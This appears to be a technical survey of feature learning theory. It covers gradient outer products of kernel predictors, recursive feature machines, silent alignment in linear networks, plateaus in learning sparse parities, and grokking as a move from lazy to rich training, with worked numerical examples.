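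Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, compare the two approaches on purely quadratic targets with Gaussian inputs. They prove that the average of y·xxᵀ recovers the central subspace once n is large compared with d log d, which is about 460 for d = 100. For KRR with a purely quadratic kernel, the share of the AGOP's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) that lies in the central subspace goes to zero if n grows more slowly than d² by a fixed power of d, however small.

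Dandi and colleagues conclude that the AGOP is uninformative below d² examples. Its top eigenvectors could still be informative, because a direction can have the largest eigenvalue and account for little of the sum of the eigenvalues. They calculate that KRR's fitted coefficients are approximately proportional to a matrix with the same eigenvectors as the average of y·xxᵀ. Squaring a matrix to form the AGOP does not change its eigenvectors.

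Suppose the target is He₂(u·x)/√2, with d = 100 and n = 5,000 examples. Up to a common factor, this approximation gives the AGOP an eigenvalue of about 2 along u. The other 99 eigenvalues also sum to about 2, but they average only 0.02. So u is clearly the top eigenvector, even though about half of the trace is noise and n is only half of d². If n grows as d^1.5, the total noise increases with d while the largest noise eigenvalue shrinks. The top eigenvectors may therefore align with the relevant subspace at a smaller n than the recovery theorem guarantees, but the approximation is too loose to prove this.

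Even so, KRR is an inefficient way to find a subspace. *The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) determines how many examples efficient algorithms need to find the hidden subspace from Gaussian inputs. They need on the order of d^(k*/2) examples, or d if that is larger, where k* extends the generative exponent to several directions. For all three targets above, k* is at most 2, so a suitable algorithm needs only on the order of d examples, even for z₁ + He₄(z₂)/√24, for which the recovery theorem requires more than d⁴.

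The objection is correct that the data contain the information and that other methods extract it with fewer examples. The theorem adds a result about the predictor itself. KRR is trained to minimize prediction error, not to identify directions, but the theorem shows that the gradients of the learned function are informative even when the function is inaccurate, and it specifies which directions they reveal. The same calculation on the predictor works for any p, whereas linear regression works only if the linear component reveals the whole subspace.

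Access to the data does not guarantee this property. A nearest-neighbour predictor, which outputs the label of the closest training input, stores all 1,000 training points from the running example, so it has all the information that KRR had. But its output is constant around almost every input, so its gradient is zero there, and its AGOP contains no information about u.

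## Using the recovered directions to improve prediction

A fitted kernel predictor can reveal u while its test error is still high, but refitting the same kernel to the same data gives the same predictor. To gain accuracy, the next fit has to treat the estimated directions differently from the rest, either by discarding all other directions or by keeping them and stretching the estimated ones.

### Keeping only the estimated direction

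Zhu and colleagues suggest first fitting KRR and taking the top r eigenvectors of its AGOP, then projecting every input onto those eigenvectors and learning the link function from the resulting r coordinates. In the running example, r = 1 and the only coordinate is û·x, where û is the estimated direction.

Even if û is not exactly u, the projection can be useful. For Gaussian inputs, û·x and u·x are standard Gaussian variables with correlation c = û·u, and the average of Heₖ(u·x) for a given û·x is cᵏHeₖ(û·x). The best function of û·x is therefore

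c·He₁(û·x) + c⁴·He₄(û·x)/√24

The projection onto the estimated direction captures a fraction c² of the linear term's variance and c⁸ of the fourth-degree term's, where c is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and u. With 1,000 examples, KRR's estimate is about 18 degrees from u, so c² is about 0.9. The projection loses 0.1 of the linear term and 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34 of the fourth-degree term, which leaves an error of 0.44 plus noise. The first kernel fit has an error of about 1.1.

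The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, using linear regression as a stand-in for the first kernel fit and including the noise:

| Examples | Angle between û and u | Error of first fit | Error of best function of û·x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27° | 1.26 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 18° | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 13° | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 6° | 1.02 | 0.06 |

The first fit barely improves after 1,000 examples, while the two-stage error keeps falling as the angle θ shrinks. For small θ, projecting adds about 5 sin²θ to the error, where 5 is the target's mean squared slope along u.

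Learning the curve adds little error because a fourth-degree polynomial in one variable has only five coefficients. Estimating them from 1,000 new examples adds about 0.002. Reusing the original 1,000 examples adds slightly more, because the fitted linear function ŵ·x already follows the noise in their labels. A second fit to those labels gives ŵ·x a coefficient of 1, although 0.9 would be best for new inputs, and this difference adds about 0.01.

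Projection fails if the first fit misses a direction. For the target z₁ + He₄(z₂)/√24, a first fit on a few thousand examples finds z₁ but not z₂. If we keep only z₁, the error cannot fall below 1.01, however much data the second stage has.

### Recursive feature machines

A recursive feature machine (RFM) stretches the estimated directions instead of discarding the others. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced the method, and *Science* published a later version of the work in 2024. The algorithm keeps a d × d matrix M that sets how much each input direction counts:

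1. Start with M equal to the identity, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit KRR with the kernel K(M^(1/2)x, M^(1/2)x′), which is the original kernel applied to rescaled inputs.
3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor over the training inputs.
4. Replace M with this AGOP and return to step 2.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues note that an earlier estimator for multi-index models also alternated between fitting a function and using its gradients, but it used local averages instead of a global kernel fit. Their own motivation came from neural networks, where they proposed that the weights of each layer in a trained fully connected network emphasize the same directions as the network's AGOP with respect to that layer's input. An RFM uses the AGOP directly to reweight its inputs.

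In one experiment, they trained an RFM on 553 pictures of airplanes and trucks, each with a small star in one corner whose colour indicated the class. The first fit classified every training picture correctly but only 55.8% of the test pictures, where guessing would get 50%. Further rounds of refitting concentrated M on the star's pixels and raised test accuracy to 100%. The gain is usually much smaller. Across 121 tabular classification datasets, the RFM averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without reweighting.

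The 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues changes step 4 to

M ← d(M̂ + ηI) / tr(M̂ + ηI)

where M̂ is the new AGOP. Dividing by the trace keeps the overall scale of the inputs fixed. The safeguard η gives every direction some weight, so that a direction missed by the first fit can still emerge later. A very large η leaves M close to the identity, and the second fit repeats the first.

With η = 0, the running example nearly matches the two-stage method. Since the first AGOP is close to ŵŵᵀ, the next fit depends on x almost only through ŵ·x. Its gradients therefore point almost entirely along ŵ, so later iterations can correct little of the original 18-degree error.

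### How far one update stretches the relevant directions

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under the conditions of their recovery theorem, one update stretches every relevant direction by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η) and leaves the perpendicular directions at their original scale, apart from errors that vanish as d grows. Here κ is a lower bound on the average squared slope of the target's low-degree part along any relevant direction. In the running example, κ = 1.

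The factor follows from the eigenvalues of M̂ + ηI, which are at least about κ + η along relevant directions and about η along all others. Since nearly all directions are irrelevant, the trace is about ηd, and the normalization divides each eigenvalue by about η. The factor includes a square root because the kernel uses M^(1/2).

The safeguard must be larger than the error in M̂, or that error would stretch irrelevant directions unevenly. For n = d^(p+δ) with δ = 1/2, the proposition therefore sets η slightly above d^(−1/4). If we ignore the small excess, η ≈ 0.32 and the stretch is about 2 at d = 100. At d = 10,000, the stretch is still only 3.3.

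The proposition describes the rescaled inputs but not the predictor fitted to them. For this second fit, Zhu and colleagues offer a conjecture based on a model in Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* In that model, the inputs vary r times as much along d₀ signal directions as along the rest, and the target depends only on the signal directions. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that KRR then needs as many examples as if the input had an effective dimension of max(d₀, d/r²) instead of d. In their simulations with d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, the error curves for different r nearly coincided when sample size was measured in powers of this effective dimension.

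Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the effective dimension for the second fit is d√η if the fit uses new inputs. For δ = 1/2 this is about d^(7/8). The highest degree that KRR can learn would then rise from p to 8p/7, rounded down, so there would be no gain until p = 7. Using the full sample size d^(p+1/2) instead of dᵖ still gives no gain for p = 1 or 2. In the running example, learning the fourth-degree term would take about d^3.5 examples instead of d⁴, or 10 million instead of 100 million.

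The conjectured effective dimension, d√η, seems too large. The stretch r is about √(κ/η), so Ghorbani and colleagues' formula, d/r², gives about dη. Expanding the kernel gives the same answer. If the update multiplies the squared length along u by m = 1 + κ/η, the kernel's coefficient for Heₖ(u·x) rises from about 1/dᵏ to (m/d)ᵏ, so the effective dimension is d/m.

With dη in place of d√η, the effective dimension is d^(3/4), and learning the fourth-degree term takes about d³ examples, or a million. The learnable degree would rise to 4p/3, which still adds no whole degree for p = 1 or 2. On either estimate, one update with this safeguard does much worse than the two-stage method, which needs about 1,000 examples to cut the error by more than half.

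### Gains over five iterations

Zhu and colleagues extended the single kernel fit to five iterations of the RFM. They report that both the test error and the angle to the central subspace "improve substantially" after the first fit. This happened in all 12 combinations of target, kernel and inputs.

It makes sense that the predictions and û improve together, since the unlearned fourth-degree term causes nearly all the error in û. A later fit that captures part of this term gives a better estimate of u, and stretching the inputs along that estimate makes the rest of the term easier to learn.

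However, the theory does not explain the size of the gains. With the experiments' safeguard of η = 1, the proposition's formula gives a first stretch of only √2 on the running example. The effective dimension is then about 50, so the fourth-degree term still requires about 50⁴, or 6 million, examples. The experiments must have used far fewer, because KRR's table of similarities for 6 million examples would have nearly 40 trillion entries.

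If later fits did learn the term, the AGOP's eigenvalue along u would rise from 1 towards 5, and the same estimate would fall to about 77,000 examples. These estimates ignore constants and assume that each fit uses new data. Zhu and colleagues prove nothing about iterations after the first update, so it remains unclear how later iterations would lower the estimate.

### Targets that depend on a few coordinates

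There are theorems about the later fits for the case where the relevant directions are individual coordinates. The 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues introduces iteratively reweighted kernel machines (IRKM), which replace the matrix M with one weight per coordinate. After each fit, the algorithm sets each weight to the predictor's average squared slope along that coordinate plus a safeguard, then scales the weights to sum to d. Each round uses new examples.

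The main result for the second fit applies to polynomials of ±1 inputs whose terms of degree at most p together involve all the relevant coordinates. With n = d^(p+δ) examples per round and a suitable safeguard, the second predictor's excess risk goes to zero as d grows. Slightly more than d examples per round are therefore enough to learn all of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, whereas ordinary KRR needs about d³.

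The gain is much larger than in the conjecture because the safeguard can be much smaller. The error in an irrelevant coordinate's weight is only of order 1/d, so for a fixed number of relevant coordinates, the safeguard can be any fixed power of d that shrinks more slowly than 1/d, whereas for general directions the proven error in the AGOP is of order d^(−1/4) at best. An effective dimension of dη, where η is the safeguard, also gives the same condition on the target's degree as the theorem, which supports dη over d√η.

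IRKM can also find coordinates that the first fit misses. Consider

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

With about d examples, the first fit detects only x₁ and x₂. The kernel's coefficient for a product of k coordinates is about the product of their weights divided by dᵏ. Once x₁ and x₂ have weights close to d and x₃ still has a weight of about 1, the coefficient for x₁x₂x₃ is about d·d·1/d³ = 1/d, the same as for a linear term in the first fit. The next round can therefore detect x₃, and a later round can detect x₄. In an experiment with d = 500 and about 270 examples per round, the fits detected both x₃ and x₄ within ten rounds.

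The number of examples depends on the leap, the largest number of new coordinates that any product adds. Zhu and colleagues prove that for a target with leap k, a fixed number of rounds with slightly more than d^(k−1/2) examples each is enough. They compare this with known results for two-layer networks trained by a form of SGD:

| Leap | IRKM, examples per round | Network, SGD steps | Both at d = 100 |
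|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d^0.5 | d | 10 and 100 |
| 2 | d^1.5 | d | 1,000 and 100 |
| 3 | d^2.5 | d² | 100,000 and 10,000 |

These counts, which ignore constants and logarithms, favour networks from leap 2 onwards. In experiments, however, IRKM outperformed networks on x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, which has leap 2. IRKM may have had an advantage, because it drew n new examples in each of up to ten rounds, while the networks trained on 2n examples. When the inputs were 200 randomly chosen pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs, the two methods performed about equally well.

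Zhu and colleagues conjecture that many of these theorems extend to multi-index models if an RFM uses new data in each round. They tested this on a randomly rotated version of the four-coordinate target above, with d = 200. The RFM gradually found the right subspace, but it needed more examples than IRKM and about 40 rounds instead of 10.

### Repeating the update on the same data

New data in every round is a demanding requirement, and the original RFM reuses one training set throughout. Each update then depends on the same noise as the last, so errors could build up. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (Cheng, Kiani and colleagues, October 2026) showed that they do not build up for linear predictors.

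In their setting, the label is a list of numbers y = Ex + noise, where E is a matrix of low rank, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. The predictor is a matrix F, so its gradients are the same everywhere and its AGOP is FᵀF. After each ridge fit with penalty λ, the algorithm multiplies the inputs by a new feature matrix

B = (FᵀF + εI)^(1/4)

where ε is the safeguard. With unlimited data, the first update finds the relevant subspace exactly, and later updates only change the weights of the directions within it.

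Better directions do not always improve prediction, even with unlimited data. Suppose E has two relevant directions with strengths (singular values) 2 and 1. For λ = 0.3 and ε = 0.04, the formulas of Cheng and colleagues give:

| True strength | First fit | After many iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Ridge regression divides each strength by 1 + λ, while the repeated updates end up subtracting roughly λ from it. Their estimates are therefore better than ridge regression's for strengths above about 1.3 and worse for weaker ones, but they also penalize irrelevant directions more heavily, which helps when data are limited and noisy.

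Cheng and colleagues prove that, with n examples, the feature matrix stays within a constant times √(d/n) of its unlimited-data counterpart at every iteration, with high probability. For d = 100, √(d/n) is 0.1 at 10,000 examples and 0.01 at a million. The theorem requires n to be at least a constant multiple of d and the rank of E to stay bounded. In simulations with 50 dimensions and rank 3, the predictor's error shrank at the expected rate. The feature matrix's error also shrank at roughly the expected rate on a large collection of web text, where the task was to predict a word from its neighbours, although such inputs violate the theorem's assumptions.

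A linear predictor cannot fit any of He₄, however well its features align with u, so these results don't show how an RFM learns the fourth-degree term. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether errors also stay bounded when a nonlinear RFM reuses its data. Their proof relies on updates that depend on the data only through the averages of xxᵀ and yxᵀ. A nonlinear RFM's gradients differ from one input to another, and its updates depend on more than those averages.

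## Neural networks that align with the task while the loss is flat

A recursive feature machine updates its kernel between fits, whereas a neural network changes its features and its predictions in a single training run. The network's features can therefore improve during a stretch of training in which its predictions are still poor and the loss barely moves, and later predictions build on those features. Researchers have worked out how this happens in linear networks with small initial weights and in networks that learn a product of a few ±1 inputs.

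### Silent alignment in a linear network

Atanasov and colleagues call it "silent alignment" when a network's NTK settles into its final shape while still very small and then grows only in overall size. The loss falls as the NTK grows.

They derive the effect for the two-layer linear network f(x) = a·(Wx), where W has one row of input weights per hidden neuron and a lists the output weights. Both start random, with an overall size σ much smaller than 1. The inputs are whitened, meaning they have the same variance in every direction. The target is s(u·x), where s is its strength.

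Let w = Wu be the list of the hidden neurons' weights along u. While the output is close to zero, the error on each example is just its label, and very small gradient steps give

da/dt = s·w and dw/dt = s·a

Each layer grows at a rate proportional to the other. The sum a + w therefore grows as e^(st) while the difference a − w shrinks as e^(−st), so the two lists become nearly equal. The weights perpendicular to u stay where they started, because the labels are uncorrelated with those directions.

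The NTK of this network is

K(x, x′) = |a|²(x·x′) + (Wx)·(Wx′)

At first, both parts of the kernel weight all directions roughly equally. As w grows, the second part gains a term |w|²(u·x)(u·x′). Since |w| approaches |a|, the kernel approaches |a|² [x·x′ + (u·x)(u·x′)]. This change takes a time of about 1/s, however small σ is.

The network's output along u is a·w, which starts near zero and grows roughly as σ²e^(2st). The network fits the target once a·w reaches s, which takes a time of about (1/2s)·log(s/σ²). The main text of the paper gives twice this time, but the exact solution in its appendix has the factor of 1/2. For s = 1 and σ = 0.001, the kernel's shape settles on a timescale of 1, and the output becomes large at a time of about 7.

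These times apply to the running example if a linear network learns it from unlimited data. The fourth-degree term is uncorrelated with every linear function, so the network trains as if the target were u·x alone. For 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons, the formulas give:

| Time | Kernel's weight on u, relative to other directions | Angle between the output's direction and u | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
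| 0 | 1.00 | about 90° | 2.01 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 28° | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 11° | 2.01 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 4° | 2.01 |
| 5 | 2.00 | below 1° | 1.99 |
| 7 | 2.00 | below 1° | 1.40 |
| 9 | 2.00 | below 1° | 1.01 |

At time 3, the network computes almost exactly the right linear function, but about 5,000 times too small. Reducing σ to a millionth would delay the fall in the error from about time 7 to about time 14 and leave the kernel's timescale unchanged.

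The kernel alignment score rises only from about 0.05 to 0.10 in this example, because half of the final kernel still treats all directions alike. Deeper networks align more strongly. With L layers, the final kernel is proportional to x·x′ + (L − 1)(u·x)(u·x′), which gives a score of about 0.35 for L = 10.

Small initial weights push training away from the lazy regime, which requires Chizat and colleagues' quantity κ to be far below 1. For a product of two weights that both equal 0.001 and a target of 1, κ is 500,000. Atanasov and colleagues use a similar ratio to argue that small initial weights make the gradients change much faster than the loss in many nonlinear networks too. Silent alignment requires this faster change, but the kernel must also stop changing shape before the loss falls.

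### Why the trained network is also a kernel predictor

Silent alignment determines what the network computes at the end of training. During the alignment phase, the NTK is so small that the predictions hardly move. Afterwards, the NTK is a fixed kernel multiplied by a growing number, which, like a rising learning rate, changes how fast the network trains but not the function it converges to. The trained network therefore matches kernel regression with λ = 0, apart from an error that vanishes as σ goes to zero. Lazy training ends the same way, but here the kernel reflects features the network learned from the labels.

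As with Bhandarkar and Hanin's one-step kernel, the learned kernel does not always help on the task it was learned from. Atanasov and colleagues show that when a linear network has whitened inputs and fewer examples than dimensions, regression with the initial kernel gives the same predictor as regression with the learned kernel. But on a second task whose direction is close to the first task's, the learned kernel gives a lower error than the initial kernel when examples are scarce.

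### Images, depth and unwhitened inputs

Atanasov and colleagues looked for the same effect in nonlinear networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network (one whose neurons compute max(z, 0)) on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. Kernel alignment settled at around t = 50, while the loss and the kernel's overall size only began to change at around t = 300. On test images, regression with the final NTK, but not the initial one, closely reproduced the network's predictions. A network trained on 1,000 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes behaved similarly.

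They also trained a Wide-ResNet, a much deeper image network, on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Alignment had finished by the time the kernel started to grow substantially, and the final kernel's predictions correlated strongly with the network's. This suggests the effect does not depend on the simple training procedure in the derivation, although the test was small.

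The theoretical case is weaker for deeper networks. In linear networks with L ≥ 3 layers, the time to align and the time for the loss to fall both grow as σ^(−(L−2)), where σ is the scale of the initial weights. Making the initial weights of a three-layer network ten times smaller lengthens both phases about tenfold. Alignment still came first in simulations, but smaller initial weights no longer widen the gap between alignment and the fall in loss relative to the length of training.

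Whitening matters because the early gradient follows v, the average of label times input. With whitened inputs, v points along u. Otherwise, v tilts towards the directions in which the inputs vary most. Suppose the inputs have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and u = (1, 1)/√2. Then v points along (4, 1), which is 31 degrees from u. The kernel first aligns with v and later has to turn towards u, because the finished network computes s(u·x). It turns while the loss is falling, but the argument above holds only if the kernel changes in size and not in shape during that time.

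Ordinary images are far from white because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Atanasov and colleagues whitened 1,000 CIFAR-10 images to different degrees. With less whitening, alignment kept changing while the loss fell, instead of settling beforehand, and the final kernel matched the network less well. It still matched much better than the initial kernel did, so the kernel learns from the task even when the data are not whitened.

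A similar problem arises when a network with several outputs has to learn directions of different strengths. With σ = 0.001, a direction of strength 2 appears in the output at a time of about 3.6, but a direction of strength 0.1 doesn't align until about 10, so the loss starts to fall before the kernel has settled.

With small enough initial weights, however, even a very large number of directions can align before the loss falls. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) prove this in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* for networks in which the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs all grow together. They assume that the inputs are whitened, that the output weights start at zero and that no relevant direction is arbitrarily weak. All the directions the network will learn then align within a time that does not depend on ρ, which measures the squared size of the initial weights. A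 direction of strength x appears in the output later, at about time log(1/ρ)/(2x), so stronger directions appear earlier. For ρ = 10⁻⁸, directions of strength 2, 1 and 0.5 appear at times of about 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4. The theorem concerns the fit to the training data, and Martin and colleagues do not analyse error on new inputs.

### Sparse parities: a target with no easy part

In a sparse parity problem, each input has d coordinates of ±1, and the label is the product of k of them, such as x₁x₂x₃. The task is to find which k coordinates matter. Averaging label times input gives the direction of a linear target, but sparse parities have no low-degree term that would identify the relevant coordinates in this way.

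A product with only some of the correct coordinates predicts the label no better than a product with none. For example, x₁x₂x₄ agrees with x₁x₂x₃ on exactly half of all inputs. For d = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of coordinates. Any method that relies only on noisy estimates of correlations needs on the order of dᵏ estimates.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found that many ordinary networks solve the task anyway. They tested 15 network designs with d = 10, 20 and 30, k = 2, 3 and 4, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, there was a learning rate at which SGD reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. For almost all designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. Every step used new examples, so the networks were not memorizing training data during the plateau.

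The explanation of Barak and colleagues starts with the gradient at initialization. Consider a single neuron max(b·x, 0) whose weights all equal 1. Apart from its sign, the average gradient for weight i is the average of

y·xᵢ·[1 if the coordinates have a non-negative sum, otherwise 0]

Because xᵢ² = 1, the product y·xᵢ contains k − 1 coordinates if xᵢ is relevant and k + 1 if it is not. The bracket is a shifted and rescaled majority vote, which correlates more strongly with products of few coordinates than with products of many. Relevant weights therefore receive larger gradients. These are the values for d = 101:

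| k | Gradient for a relevant weight | Gradient for an irrelevant weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00001 |

In both cases the relevant weights stand out clearly in the exact gradient, but the signal for k = 4 is about 100 times weaker, so estimating it takes about 10,000 times as many examples. In general, about d^(k−1) examples are enough to identify the relevant coordinates from this one gradient, ignoring logarithmic factors. (For odd k the neuron also needs a bias term, because a majority vote has no correlation with products of an even number of coordinates.)

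Barak and colleagues use this to prove that two-layer ReLU networks converge when k is even, the initial weights are ±1 and each batch has about dᵏ examples. With batches this large, a single step separates the right coordinates from the others. Training with small batches presumably accumulates the same signal over many steps. The theorem does not cover small batches, although the experiments succeeded even with one example per step.

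### How growing weights leave the error unchanged

To explain the plateau, Barak and colleagues analyse a simplified network that splits the coordinates into k blocks, each with one relevant coordinate. The network takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums. Training maximizes the average product of the label and the output.

Suppose there are three blocks of 100 coordinates and all weights start at 1. The average gradient for irrelevant weights is zero, so they stay at 1. The gradient for a relevant weight is the product of the relevant weights in the other two blocks. If all three equal v, then dv/dt = v², which gives v = 1/(1 − t). The 99 irrelevant terms in each block add up to noise with a standard deviation of about 10, so the block's sum reliably has the right sign only once v is well above 10.

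| Time | Relevant weight v | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 47% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weights are twice as large as all the others, but the error has fallen by only 0.2 percentage points. The error stays above 49% for about 71% of training. With 10,000 coordinates per block, that share rises to about 97%. Barak and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% as the blocks grow, for any k of at least 3.

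In ordinary networks, the largest change in any single weight since initialization was chosen as the measure of progress because it can separate signal from noise. Noise moves each weight like a random walk, so the distance from its starting value grows as the square root of the number of steps. The gradient signal pushes relevant weights steadily in one direction, so their movement grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually exceeds the movement due to noise. The measure rose throughout the plateau, and clearly differently from how it did in training on random labels. The loss began to fall only when the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones.

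The evidence that the network gradually learns features comes more from its weights and the gradient analysis than from a measure that predicts when training will succeed. Barak and colleagues point out that an algorithm that checks every possible set in a fixed order also has such a measure, the number of sets it has checked, so the measure alone does not prove gradual learning.

### Evidence against random search

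Barak and colleagues found evidence that SGD does not find the right coordinates by random search. A random search over sets of coordinates would be most likely to succeed on its first try, and the chance of finishing at each later step would decline steadily. Over a million training runs, they saw no such early successes. Convergence times also depended mainly on the initial weights. Runs that started from the same weights but drew different examples took similar amounts of time, which is hard to explain if SGD succeeds by chance.

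Widening the network reduced the typical time to success only up to a certain width. Barak and colleagues tested widths from one neuron to 3 million for k = 3 and d = 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. Extra neurons mostly prevented unusually slow runs. If each neuron searched independently, a network with 1,000 times as many neurons should finish about 1,000 times sooner.

These results make blind search an unlikely explanation, but the plateau is not inevitable. In networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons and polynomial activations, the error declined from the start. The plateau also depends on the optimizer. In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), two-layer ReLU networks learned parities with up to 400 coordinates. The plateau typically ended after a few epochs when the hidden layer used a modified gradient, but lasted far longer with ordinary SGD.

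### Two reasons for a flat curve

In silent alignment, the network's output is too small. At time 3, multiplying the linear network's output by about 5,000, without changing the direction of any weight, would bring its test error to within 0.01 of its final value of 1.01.

Rescaling does not improve a parity network's accuracy, which depends only on the sign of the output. Noise from the many irrelevant weights hides the effect of the relevant ones until they pass a threshold. Keeping only the largest weight in each block at time 0.5 would remove that noise and reveal the progress, reducing the error from 49.8% to zero.

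The linear network can take all its steps on one training set, so the delay adds computation but requires no extra data. In Barak and colleagues' main experiments, every step used new examples, so a longer plateau also required more data.

### Which initial weights produce the effect

Silent alignment requires the right balance between the layers as well as small initial weights. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solve the training dynamics of a linear network with one hidden neuron, f(x) = a(w·x), for whitened inputs. When both layers have the same learning rate, the difference δ = a² − |w|² keeps its initial value throughout training.

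If δ = 0 and the weights are small, the network aligns with the task while the loss is still flat. If δ is large and positive, w quickly aligns with the target, but the kernel barely changes because the term a²(x·x′) dominates it, so the network is lazy by that measure.

If δ is large and negative, there is no hidden progress, because every improvement in alignment lowers the loss immediately. The network first fits as much of the target as it can without turning w. For a target of strength 1, the remaining loss is then proportional to 1 − φ², where φ is the cosine of the angle between w and the target's direction. After that, φ grows at the rate φ(1 − φ²)/|δ|, so it takes about 3|δ| units of time to go from 0.1 to 0.9.

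*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) extends the exact solutions to two-layer linear networks with many outputs, again with whitened inputs. The number λ measures how much larger the output layer's weights are than the input layer's. At λ = 0, the network learns each direction along an S-shaped curve, with a plateau if the initial weights are small. When λ is very large or very negative, the plateau disappears. If the initial weights also match the task's directions, the error then shrinks as e^(−|λ|t) in every direction, regardless of the direction's strength. At these extreme values of λ, the NTK stays almost fixed in networks with equal numbers of inputs and outputs, but the layer with the smaller weights still takes on the structure of the task. A measure based on the NTK misses this change because that layer contributes too little to the kernel.

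ReLU networks behave differently when the output layer starts out larger, because their kernel also depends on which neurons are active for which inputs. When the input weights change direction, they change this pattern and therefore the kernel. Kunin and colleagues find that such networks can learn features faster than balanced ones, with little movement in the weights. In an experiment with 100-dimensional inputs and labels from a small ReLU network, test error was lowest with small overall weights and a larger output layer. Making the first layer's initial weights smaller also reduced the number of examples that deep networks needed to learn a synthetic hierarchical task.

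These exact solutions all assume infinitely small training steps. With larger steps, the kernel can continue to align late in training. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) compares networks trained from the same initial weights to about the same loss. In a two-layer linear network, larger learning rates raised kernel alignment more. In a small vision transformer (an image network built from attention layers), alignment rose in stages, each following a period in which the loss surface around the current weights became less sharply curved.

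## Grokking: does the representation change before test accuracy rises?

In grokking, a model's training error falls early and its test error falls much later. In between, the model fits its training data almost perfectly but does no better than chance on new data. This differs from the plateaus in the previous section, since in silent alignment the training loss stays flat along with the test loss, and parity networks receive new examples at every step. A grokking model keeps training on a fixed set of examples it has already fitted.

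Researchers first reported grokking in 2022, in networks trained on modular arithmetic. Addition modulo 61 wraps around at 61, so 40 + 30 = 9. The model is trained on the sums of only some of the 61² = 3,721 pairs of numbers. Each number is encoded as a list of 61 entries, with a 1 in the number's own position and 0 elsewhere. An input joins two of these lists, so it has 122 coordinates. In this encoding, 5 is no closer to 6 than to 50.

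### A late move out of the kernel regime

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that a grokking network starts in the kernel regime, where it fits the training data with its initial features, and learns better features only later. On this account, the representation hardly changes during most of the delay before test accuracy rises.

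Their main example is a two-layer network with D inputs and N neurons:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(wᵢ·x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

Only the weights wᵢ change during training. The target is y = ½(β·x)², which depends on a single direction β. The output scale α is the inverse of the constant γ from earlier, and Kumar and colleagues adjust the learning rate in the same way, so a large α makes training lazy.

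The number ε sets how well the initial kernel suits the target. For a wide untrained network, the NTK is proportional to

K(x, x′) = x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)²

The target has no linear part, so only the second term helps the network learn it. With input coordinates of variance 1/D, a lazy network needs about D²/(2ε²) examples. (The paper's text has ε in place of ε², but ε² follows from its formula for the kernel.) For D = 100, that is 5,000 examples when ε = 1 and 80,000 when ε = 0.25. A network that learns features needs only somewhat more than D examples.

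Grokking can happen when the number of training examples is between these two numbers, too few for the network to generalize in the lazy regime but enough for it to find β. With fewer examples the network never generalizes, and with many more its test error follows its training error from the start.

For this network, the test error splits exactly into three parts:

¼(|β|² − αε tr M)²/D² + |αεM − ββᵀ|²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D

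Here w̄ is the average of the weight vectors and M is the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ. The first term measures whether the weights have the right overall size, the second measures how far they are from aligning with β, and the third measures the linear part of the output, which should be zero because the target has no linear part. In a run that groks, the third term grows first, because the initial kernel favours linear functions, and the test error rises. The weights begin to align with β after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, and the test error then falls. Because misalignment is part of the test error, alignment can improve before accuracy does only if one of the other terms offsets the gain.

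Raising α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and lowering α removed it. At very large α the test loss stayed high, because the network remained a kernel predictor. Lowering ε also lengthened the delay but reduced the final test loss. The networks with worse initial features had to learn new ones and ended up with better features.

Kumar and colleagues also varied how well the kernel fit the task, without changing α, by replacing the labels with eigenvectors of the initial kernel's similarity table. The network generalized immediately with the first eigenvector as labels, grokked with the 70th, and never generalized with the 100th.

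Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, and it grokked while its weights grew. This is a counterexample to earlier explanations that attributed grokking to weight decay or shrinking weights. Other researchers had caused grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the initial weights. Kumar and colleagues eliminated it by lowering α while keeping the large initial weights. Lowering α to 0.15 also eliminated grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition.

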